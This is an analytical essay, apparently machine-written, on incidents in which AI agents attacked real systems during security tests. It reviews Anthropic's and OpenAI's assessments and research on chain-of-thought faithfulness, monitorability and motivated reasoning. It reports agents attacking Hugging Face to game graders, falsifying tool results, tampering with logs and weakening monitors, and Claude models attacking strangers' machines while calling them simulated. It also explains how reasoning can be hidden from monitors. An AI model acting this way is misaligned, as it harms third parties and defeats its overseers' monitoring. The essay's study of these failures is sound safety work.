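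Many of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how their answers would be checked. ExploitGym requires an agent to get its flag by exploiting one specified flaw, and some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without solving the task. They didn't submit the flags, because they thought a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way.

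OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents were wrong about the scorer. But their behaviour is hard to explain unless they were acting on this belief. They spent days on schemes that would otherwise have been pointless, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group. Mythos 5's actions are much weaker evidence that it believed its statements about a simulation, because most of those actions would have served its plan equally well if it had known the internet was real.

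This evidence has limits. The check on whether agents understood they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. OpenAI let them publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, so many of their examples are paraphrases. The agents had also falsified some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were small trials.

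The agents apparently made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though they tried hard to disguise the record of their actions. OpenAI's own review likewise found the models "highly explicit in their CoT" about trying to deceive the automated graders.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models worked under different conditions, so these cases don't show that OpenAI's models are more candid. ExploitGym's instructions specified which flaw to use and included a warning that other methods would fail, while the prompts in the Claude incidents set no limits on where to look. An agent that has just broken out of its test environment can also less plausibly argue that everything outside is part of the test.

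### Anthropic's July explanation and its September correction

In its July report, Anthropic largely accepted what its models had written. It said Claude had acted on the false belief that everything it could reach was in scope, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

Anthropic had a reasonable case, because it had misinformed the models in its own prompts and realistic targets are normal in such tests. The models had used simple techniques over a connection that was already open, and Anthropic saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. But it wrote that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

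Critics objected at the time that Anthropic couldn't tell what Claude believed from its reasoning trace alone. They pointed out that the company could have edited the reasoning to see whether the attacks stopped, or examined the models' internal activity, but hadn't reported doing either.

Some critics thought the models' belief that they were in a simulation was part of the problem. If training rewards a model for completing tasks, the model may learn to adopt whatever beliefs let it continue. It could then sincerely write that it was in a simulation and still be badly aligned, because it hadn't reached that belief by weighing the evidence. The argument from the 2026 date was their best example.

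They also weren't persuaded by Anthropic's suggestion that its more advanced models had responded better. The three models in the July report had each faced a different task, and the one that stopped had first scanned thousands of targets and broken into a real company. Anthropic itself had warned that this wasn't a controlled comparison.

Others defended the company's interpretation. They said that the models hadn't set out to harm real people, and that one had stopped when it recognised a real victim, which OpenAI's agents had not done. At action 81, Mythos 5 briefly told itself that it was on the real internet, though one defender claimed it never had.

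Another commenter argued that if Claude was merely confused, developers could protect against this fairly easily by giving it a reliable signal whenever it reached the public internet. This also makes the July interpretation testable, since a model that is only confused should stop once it gets good evidence. When Anthropic later tried this with Mythos 5, strong hints had little effect on its behavior, but telling it outright that it was on the public internet mostly stopped it.

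In September Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation, explaining that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had inferred what Claude believed from its repeated references to a simulation. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. These were biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively in ways that favour continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on its task despite a recognisable risk of harming others.

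The correction changed which model looked worst. In July, Anthropic had singled out Opus 4.7 as the only model that continued to attack after learning that its target was probably real. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5 and credited Opus 4.7 with at least accepting that the company was real. Taking the traces at face value had made Opus 4.7 look worse than Mythos 5, even though Opus 4.7 described its target more accurately and Mythos 5 kept explaining away the evidence that its target was real.

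Anthropic did not claim that Claude had known the truth all along, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. It still held that the models had kept to their assigned tasks and hadn't tried to hide what they did. It also maintained that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

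## What would it mean to say that a model believed or intended something?

Anthropic's July and September reports agree that the Claude models were trying to find a flag. They differ on how the models came to treat strangers' computers as part of the exercise, and on how far that excuses the models. Arguments about whether a model "intended" an attack often depend on a difference like this, because the word covers several things, and one can be true of a model without the others.

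### Four parts of intent

One part is the goal, meaning what the model was trying to bring about. A model can take harmful steps towards a harmless goal. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* distinguishes a person's desire to cause a particular result from any ulterior motive behind it. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on purpose so that other machines would run it, even though its motive for doing so was to get the flag.

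Another part is the model's belief about its situation, such as whether the package registry was real. A third part is whether the model foresees harm. A model can foresee harm without wanting it. It can also know that a website is real without expecting to hurt anyone, for example if it only means to read a public page. Foresight also comes in degrees, as when Mythos 5 was "fairly confident" that the internet was simulated.

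The last part is whether the model thought it had permission. Opus 4.7 and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face both knew their targets were real. Opus 4.7 assumed the company was part of the exercise, but many of the OpenAI agents wrote that they had no authorisation. An investigator who asked only whether the model knew its target was real would treat the two cases alike.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

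Three of these parts depend on what the model believed, and philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Daniel Dennett's account is based on prediction. To predict a chess program's next move, people usually ignore its code and ask what a player who wanted to win would do in that position. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its circumstances, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, if this works reliably over a wide range of behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs.

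*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, which summarises Dennett's essay "True Believers", recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a given AI system as an agent, instead of debating whether AI systems "are agents". Some readers take Dennett to mean that beliefs are just behaviour, but a commenter on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* disagrees, pointing out that Dennett criticised behaviourism and thought that beliefs and goals exist.

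On this account, "Mythos 5 believed the registry was simulated" is partly a claim about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, we would expect the model to have stopped had it learned that the registry was real, provided it cared about not harming strangers. That proviso makes the claim hard to test, because behaviour is evidence about beliefs and wants together. Publishing the package is equally consistent with a model that thinks the registry is fake and would never harm a stranger, and with one that knows the registry is real and wants the flag more than it wants to avoid harm. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change the model's evidence about the registry and see whether the model stops.

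Dennett's method also assumes that the agent is roughly rational, so it starts from what the agent *ought* to believe. Mythos 5 had good evidence that it was on the real internet. An investigator who applied the method in a simple way would therefore conclude that the model believed this, whatever it wrote. The investigator could instead suppose that the model formed its beliefs in a biased way, but would then need separate evidence of the bias. Without that evidence, the investigator could explain almost any behaviour by assuming a convenient bias.

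### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose which event would win them a dollar. A model can't receive the dollar and might not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that language models have too limited a range of behaviour to give much evidence, since they don't plan far ahead. That argument is now out of date, because a run of 1,881 actions provides plenty of behaviour to interpret.

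Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model. Researchers can read every number in a model's computations, change some of them and rerun the model from the same state, which nobody can do with a person. One tool is a probe, a small separate program that takes in some of the model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is treating a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for deciding whether the probe has found something like a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

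Accuracy means that the readings should mostly be right about settled facts the model ought to know, such as whether Paris is in France. Coherence means that the readings should be consistent with each other. If the model represents "this registry is real" as true, it should represent "this registry is not real" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation should work across subjects.

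The remaining standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it decides what to write. In one of the paper's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers then alter the model's internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

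Herrmann and Levinstein argue that meeting one standard is not enough. In earlier work, they tested probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

This is a serious problem for anyone investigating a hacking incident. An investigator can check a probe on facts about cities, but needs it to work on a sentence like "the server I am attacking is real". This is about the model's own circumstances, and the model may well be wrong about it. The investigator is therefore relying on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against it from another team, which found that models seemed to represent truth differently even for closely related kinds of statements.

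They also don't specify how stable a belief has to be over time. Mythos 5 changed its stated view between actions 81 and 82, so there may be no single answer to what it believed "during the incident". An investigator should at least say which action a claim about the model's belief refers to.

### Doubts about both accounts

Some researchers think neither account should be applied to language models. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use "inflationists" for people who accept at least some everyday talk about models' mental states, and "deflationists" for their opponents. Deflationists often argue that a language model only predicts the next word, so it can't really know anything.

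Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans to reproduce, and they still came to track the truth about many things because it was useful. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. They are claiming only that such a system could have beliefs, which is much weaker than claiming that any particular model does. They accept that language models may contain nothing that meets their standards for belief, and think that talk of belief would then be of little use.

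The two accounts can also be combined. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that attributing beliefs to a model requires evidence from its behaviour as well as its internals. That seems right for these incidents, because an internal signal meaning "real" is much stronger evidence of belief if the model acts differently when the signal changes.

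In its September assessment, Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning, and what the evidence showed. They could still make progress, because many of the practical questions don't depend on what counts as belief. For example, inflationists and deflationists can use the same test to find out whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had read in a tool result that the registry was real.

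### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers have long had to judge people's states of mind from what they did and said. The American Law Institute's 1962 *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, recognises four grades of culpability. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them, from most to least blameworthy, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

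Suppose someone publishes malicious software that damages a stranger's computer. They caused the damage purposely if that was their aim, and knowingly if they were practically certain it would happen. They were reckless if they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

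The Code applies these grades separately to each element of an offence, which is useful for describing the Mythos 5 incident. The model purposely had machines run its code. But if its trace was truthful, it did not know that the machines belonged to strangers, and was at most reckless or negligent about that. Saying only that it "intended the attack" leaves out this difference.

*§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* explains that a mistake of fact excuses a person if it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. Someone who sincerely thought a registry was fake didn't knowingly attack a real one, however poor their reasons. Where negligence is enough for guilt, the belief must also be reasonable. According to Open Casebook's *Introduction to Element Analysis & Interpreting Statutes*, the Code defines a reasonable belief as one that the person is not reckless or negligent in holding. A sincere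 belief can fail this test if it comes from biased reasoning.

Anthropic uses both of the lower grades, recklessness and negligence, more loosely than the law does. Its definition of recklessness doesn't require the model to have noticed the danger, though in law failing to notice would usually be negligence. Mythos 5 comes closer to legal recklessness, because it had considered the danger before it went ahead. Anthropic also called that model's assessment of its situation negligent, because the model never properly checked. Opus 4.7 is a less clear case. Anthropic called its attack reckless, but the model hardly considered whether it had permission, so a lawyer might well call it negligent on that point.

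The comparison with criminal law fails in several ways. A court can ask how a law-abiding person would have acted in the defendant's situation, but there is no accepted equivalent for a model. Many of the environments in which Anthropic's models trained were simulated, and few human hackers have had so much of their experience in simulations. Mistaking a real system for a simulation would be careless in a person but may be more understandable in a model. It could also be more dangerous in a model, if the model makes the same mistake every time.

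A court also judges one act by one person, whereas investigators can rerun a model from the same point and mostly want to know how often it misbehaves. The internal research model, for example, rarely decided to stop again in reruns. A court would give a defendant credit for stopping once, but a developer deciding whether to release the model should care more about the reruns.

Finally, the law ranks people by blame, and the most blameworthy model isn't necessarily the most dangerous. A person who knowingly harms others is more to blame than one who has convinced themselves that nobody will be hurt. But a self-deceived model may be harder to catch than one that knowingly attacks a stranger, because it will write that everything is fine, which may mislead a monitor, while the other may write something incriminating.

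In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, Robinson criticizes American criminal codes for typically combining two questions about risk: which risks people are forbidden to create, and when a person who created one deserves punishment. Evaluators can answer the first question without knowing anything about a model's mind. They can forbid agents from publishing code on a public registry during a test, and treat any upload as a serious failure even while they still disagree about what the model believed.

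### Five explanations of the same words

Suppose a trace describes a real company's server as "simulated" or "in scope" just before the model attacks it. At least five explanations are possible.

- Honest mistake: the model weighed the evidence fairly and got the wrong answer.
- Biased reasoning: the model read the evidence selectively, in a way that let it carry on. It may have sincerely accepted the conclusion.
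- Indifference: the model would have attacked whether or not the target was real, and wrote "simulated" without caring much if it was true.
- Concealment: the model took the target to be real and wrote something else because it expected someone to read the trace.
- Mistaken belief in authorisation: the model may have known that the target was real, but thought that it was allowed to attack it.

These explanations predict different results if investigators change the situation. The table assumes a model that would rather not harm strangers or break rules, unless the explanation implies otherwise.

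| Explanation | Make it clearer that the target is real | Deny authorisation | Ask in private | Show the evidence out of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Accepts that it is real and stops | Stops | Same answer | Reads it much as it did during the run |
| Biased reasoning | Explains away hints, but may stop if told outright | Looks for an exception, but may stop if the ban is plain | Much the same answer | Reads more of it as real |
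| Indifference | May admit that it is real, but continues | Stops only if it cares about permission | Same answer | Reads more of it as real, because it now has to consider the question |
| Concealment | Changes its story if it has to, but continues if it expects to get away with it | Continues if it expects to get away with it | Admits more | Reads more of it as real, unless it is still concealing |
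| Mistaken belief in authorisation | Continues | Stops | Same answer | Reads the target as real, but may still think the attack is allowed |

Anthropic ran versions of all four tests, though not every test on every model. None of them is decisive alone. Showing the evidence to a fresh copy of the model, out of context, removes any bias the model built up during the run, but it also removes the evaluator's statement that there was no internet access. An unbiased reader would have given that statement some weight, so an honest mistake could also make the two readings differ. A better comparison would give the fresh copy the same instructions but none of the earlier reasoning.

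Even when asked in private, a model that is concealing something may not believe the promise of privacy and so give the same answer as an honest one. A model may also change its answer just because the question's wording suggests that the investigator expects a confession.

The direction of a model's errors is another clue. Honest mistakes should sometimes favour stopping and sometimes continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected motivated reasoning in Mythos 5 partly because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that its target was simulated.

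More than one explanation can be true of the same run. Mythos 5 could have started with an honest mistake, because its instructions said it was in a simulation, and then become biased after taking hundreds of actions to carry out its plan. It could also have been biased about whether the registry was real while being fairly indifferent to the answer.

### How much the statement itself can show

In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person. The project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. The model often took this as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI agent that was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues objected that the file was just as likely to be there if the maintainer was a human who used a coding assistant, so it wasn't evidence either way.

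An investigator can make the same error with a trace. The sentence "this is a simulation" is good evidence of an honest mistake only if the model would have been much less likely to write it under the other explanations. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival is true. Bayes' rule states that

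odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model making an honest mistake would call its target simulated 90% of the time, and a model reasoning in a biased way would do so 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of honest mistake to bias is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. An investigator who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should, after reading such a statement, think bias only very slightly more likely.

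The next table extends the example to all five explanations. For simplicity, suppose that exactly one of them is true and that each starts at 20%. The investigator first reads that the target is simulated, then reruns the model with strong hints that the target is real and sees the model attack anyway. All the numbers are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Explanation | Chance of writing "simulated" | Probability after reading it | Chance of attacking despite strong hints | Probability after both |
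|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 90% | 27% | 10% | 4% |
| Biased reasoning | 95% | 28% | 70% | 33% |
| Indifference | 60% | 18% | 90% | 27% |
| Concealment | 80% | 24% | 80% | 32% |
| Mistaken belief in authorisation | 10% | 3% | 90% | 4% |

A model that thinks it has permission to attack a real company has little reason to call the company simulated, so the statement lowers the probability of mistaken belief in authorisation from 20% to 3%. But the probability of an honest mistake rises only from 20% to 27%, and biased reasoning and concealment also become more likely. If the model had written "in scope" instead, mistaken belief in authorisation would have remained a strong candidate.

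The rerun mainly helps identify honest mistakes, because a model making one would usually stop. It does little to separate bias, indifference and concealment, because the model would probably continue in all three cases. To tell those apart, the investigator would need a test where they would lead to different behavior, such as telling the model outright that the target is real or asking it in private.

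Finding the same statement many times doesn't help much either. Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 actions, but it rereads its earlier text, or a summary of it, before each action, so one early conclusion could have produced most of the later statements. If the judgements had been independent, even a small difference in likelihood would have added up.

In a real investigation nobody knows the percentages, and much of the disagreement about Claude's beliefs is about what they are. When Anthropic inferred in July that Claude believed what it repeatedly wrote, it in effect assumed that a model would seldom write such things for any other reason. Investigators could test that assumption by studying how often models call a target simulated when there is independent evidence of bias or concealment.

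## Why might written reasoning differ from what drives the action?

Nobody has measured how often models call a target simulated for reasons other than believing it. Researchers have measured how often a model's reasoning trace omits something that clearly affected its answer, which is simpler to do. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer or action. An unfaithful trace can omit a cause or invent one, and most experiments look for omissions because they are easier to detect.

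### Testing faithfulness with hints

In the usual experiment, researchers ask the model each multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The researchers then read the trace from the second run. They count it as faithful if the model mentions relying on the professor, and as unfaithful if the model argues for C from the facts of the question and never mentions the professor.

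Suppose a model answers 700 questions without a hint, and each answer differs from the one researchers will later hint at. When they add the hints, the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of those traces, so its measured faithfulness is 60/200, or 30%. But models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the switches would have happened without the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 20 questions when asked all 700 again without hints, the hints caused only about 180 of the 200 switches, and the corrected faithfulness is 60/180, or 33%.

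The first studies of this kind, in 2023, used models that explained their answers only because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

A model that doesn't mention the professor may still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately, so these figures don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. The hints were also so easy to use that the models didn't need to write about them. But the influences that matter in a hacking test may be just as simple. A model could rely on the evaluator's statement that there is no internet access, or favour whatever lets it finish the task, without mentioning either.

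Another method compares the trace with the model's internal activity as it writes. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* trained probes to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from their internal activity partway through a trace. It also interrupted the models to make them answer immediately, and had another language model predict the final answer from the text so far.

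On easier questions that mostly tested recall, the probes and the forced answers often revealed the final answer from the start, while the language model reading the text could not yet guess it. The models had in effect already settled on an answer but kept writing as if they were still deciding. On harder questions that needed several steps, all three methods were inaccurate at first and improved together, so the text followed the model's changing answer fairly closely.

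Words such as "Wait" and "Aha", which look like changes of mind, appeared twice as often in responses where the probes showed low confidence. But a given "Wait" or "Aha" did not reliably coincide with a shift in the internal prediction. For example, when Mythos 5 debated at action 82 whether it was in a simulation, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether its answer was still undecided when the passage began, even though the passage reads like real deliberation.

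### When a model has to write to think

The best argument for trusting traces is that models need them for some tasks. A model produces text one token at a time and passes data through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can do in a row. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When a task requires this, the trace must contain much of the computation, and a reader has a chance of following it.

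METR tested this idea in 2025 by repeating the hint experiment with hints that took some work to use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* reported that when a hint was too complicated to use without written reasoning, the models' traces nearly always showed that they were using it. A Google DeepMind paper from the same year, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, reached a similar conclusion.

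Written reasoning can also make misconduct much easier to detect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, includes two tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra monitors for sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of cases when given both the reasoning and the actions, but only 54% when given the actions alone.

The argument from difficulty is weaker when applied to intent. Breaking into a company's network takes hundreds of dependent steps, so a model probably has to write down much of its plan. Deciding that a website is real, or that it would be convenient to call it fake, takes a person only seconds, so a model may not need to write that reasoning down. A trace could therefore record accurately how Mythos 5 got its account on PyPI without showing why it treated PyPI as simulated. The internal research model is a partial exception, because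 its long investigation of whether its internet was real probably required writing.

### How much can models do without writing?

Current models can do far more without visible reasoning than the models of 2025 could. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

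凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on these findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how long a human would need, used as a measure of difficulty; the model itself answers almost at once.

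In the September analysis, researchers tried to measure the same ability across 37 benchmarks by estimating a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few failures to pinpoint its horizon. On the short-answer tests, the raw calculation gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

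One reader objected that the analysts had no good reason to assume those failures. The analysts replied that it would be surprising if a model could do a task of several days without writing, but acknowledged that their method was rough. The direction of change is clearer than the exact figure. When they instead left out every benchmark that Astra had mastered, which probably gives too low an answer, they still got 9.2 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. They had earlier forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. But a 50% horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. Astra's 80% horizon was only about a minute and a half.

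Readers also disagreed about what this means for oversight. One argued that a few minutes of hidden thought is enough for a model to consider whether it wants to escape and which harmless-looking action would help it explore. Another replied that even an hour is too little to plan a long operation against competent monitors. Both could be right, but the first point matters more here because investigators of these incidents need to know about a brief judgement rather than a long plan.

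OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. One is better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Researchers measure progress at this stage by perplexity, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i*,

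perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity, meaning they are less uncertain on average about the next token, were better at reasoning without writing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, makes the same argument and asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. Since lower perplexity is one of developers' main aims, models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing unless developers change their approach.

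A model's architecture can matter too. draganover points to reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends data through the same layers several times. If so, Astra can do more steps in a row before it has to write anything, which weakens the argument from difficulty.

Written tokens can also help a model compute without showing a reader what it is computing. In the September analysis, Astra scored 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately. Its score rose by about 12 percentage points when the analysts put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. The numbers had nothing to do with the problems, so the model must have used the extra tokens for calculations that it didn't write down. Even a long trace may therefore leave out some of the model's reasoning.

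### Can models choose what they write?

A model might also be able to keep particular thoughts out of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls this controllability, and tests it by telling a model what its reasoning should or shouldn't contain. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this. In open-weight models, controllability rose somewhat with size, but fell with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. But by November, OpenAI had found that controllability can increase through training on text written by other models and through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

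According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when asked, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This difficulty is some evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 deliberately maintained a false story through 1,881 actions. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could leave out a single awkward thought at an important moment. AISI also explicitly told the models what to omit, and did not measure how often models omit content unprompted.

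OpenAI's measurements also show a decline in monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study from December 2025, scored how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour by multiplying the share of bad runs it caught by the share of good runs it correctly passed. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it passes no good runs. The study found that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability. When OpenAI released Astra, however, it reported a decrease. The company's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, says the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

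Even so, Astra's traces revealed some serious misconduct. OpenAI found that agents running on the model had tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken monitoring inside the company, but their reasoning about it remained transparent. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. A confession in a trace is still strong evidence of misconduct, since a model has little reason to invent one, but the absence of a confession is now weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

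### How training changes what a model writes

Training can change a trace without changing the behaviour it describes, most simply by rewarding or punishing the model for what it writes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning. The researchers therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on reasoning traces.

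This kind of pressure can also arise by accident. Anthropic has disclosed that the code that calculated rewards had access to some of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning during training. That doesn't show that the model learned to hide anything, but investigators can't assume its traces were free of such pressure.

Developers can also influence reasoning traces without scoring them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the same parts of a model often produce both its reasoning and its final answer. If training rewards answers that look good to a judge, the habit of writing things that look good may spread to the reasoning. The paper also describes a slower route, in which developers read the traces over many training runs and fix any badly built training tasks they find models exploiting. This removes the exploits that the models wrote about, while those they did not mention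 remain in training and keep earning rewards.

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by training against a model's internal activity instead of its words. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). Its researchers trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating, and penalised them when a probe detected signs of deception. Some models became honest. Others kept cheating but wrote a justification alongside the cheat, and the probe no longer flagged them. Models were more likely to become honest when the researchers combined a strong penalty with a limit on how far training could change the model.

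The cheating models in the FAR.AI study ended up writing something rather like the Mythos 5 trace, which explains why a harmful action is acceptable. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it trained Mythos 5 against a deception detector. But the FAR.AI result shows that training can produce justifications because of their effect on a detector, whether or not they are true.

### Learning to reason towards a conclusion

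All of these problems concern a gap between the trace and the process that produced the action, but a trace can mislead even without such a gap. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish faithfulness from motivated reasoning, in which a reasoner works towards an outcome it already favours by stressing the points for it and playing down those against. A model that reasons this way and writes it all down is still fully faithful. Anthropic's term "biased reasoning" covers much the same thing.

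Howe and Carroll tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning differ from what drives its actions. They trained five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One was rewarded for complying with harmful requests. The other four learned to recommend risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs and delayed payoffs, respectively. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to each of roughly 230 prompts, and training moved it towards its highest-scoring response and away from its lowest. The reward depended partly on the format of the reasoning, but not on its content.

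The researchers then gave each version a "constitution", a list of principles in its prompt that called for the opposite of what it had learned. The version trained on harmful requests, for example, was told to consider the user's intent and the risks of helping. All five versions followed their constitutions less as training went on. In their reasoning, they interpreted the principles as supporting what they were going to do anyway, and rarely said they were ignoring them. One wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. Another was told to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took a smaller immediate reward, writing that it might not need the money in a year.

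To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them rated 50 examples by hand, matching Gemini's score on 27 and coming within one point on 46. The average rating rose steadily over training in all five settings.

The opposite pairs are the most convincing part of the design. When a model trained to be cautious was told to take risks, its reasoning still favored caution, and the reverse happened with a model trained to take risks. If the models had just misunderstood the questions, their mistakes shouldn't have matched their training so closely.

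Howe and Carroll also tested whether the arguments would fool a monitor. The monitor, an untrained copy of the same small model, saw the constitution and the final answer, first without the reasoning and then with it. In a growing number of cases, it spotted the violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. When Gemini was the monitor, at most two of about 60 examples fooled it. In the sabotage test, by contrast, seeing the reasoning raised detection from 54% to 99%. Reading the reasoning presumably helps a monitor when the agent admits what it is doing, but can mislead the monitor when the agent makes excuses.

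These results may not apply directly to the Claude incidents. The model was tiny by current standards, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Every reward in training conflicted with the later instructions, whereas a developer's training data would contain such conflicts only occasionally. In the main prompt, the researchers also asked the four versions trained on payoffs and risk what they thought the right answer was before they worked through the principles, which encourages rationalisation. When the researchers removed that step, the models obeyed the constitution more often, but in most settings their obedience still declined as training continued.

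The study does show that a conflict between what training favours and what the instructions favour is enough to produce motivated reasoning, even without any reward for deception or pressure on the reasoning trace. Something similar could have happened to Mythos 5 if its training on difficult tasks had strongly favoured finishing them, while its safety training had discouraged attacks on strangers. Concluding that the strangers were simulated would have removed the conflict.

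### Anthropic's search for the cause

Anthropic used a language model to search its training records for episodes in which Claude recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. Between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes met this description, depending on the model and the stage of training.

Most of the flagged episodes in Mythos 5's training were mild. Of all flagged episodes, 42% involved some version of the argument that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. Another 19% involved invented excuses for giving up, and 13% involved loopholes, such as deciding that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. Only 0.5% relied on the claim that the situation wasn't real.

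Anthropic also searched for reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused as simulated. These appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in a group of tasks where the model operated websites and programs through a graphical interface. Some of these tasks were broken, and when the intended solution was unavailable, the model tried things like guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one episode, it was trying to buy a ticket without a card of its own and wrote that using a colleague's might be financial misuse. It went ahead because it was in a sandbox.

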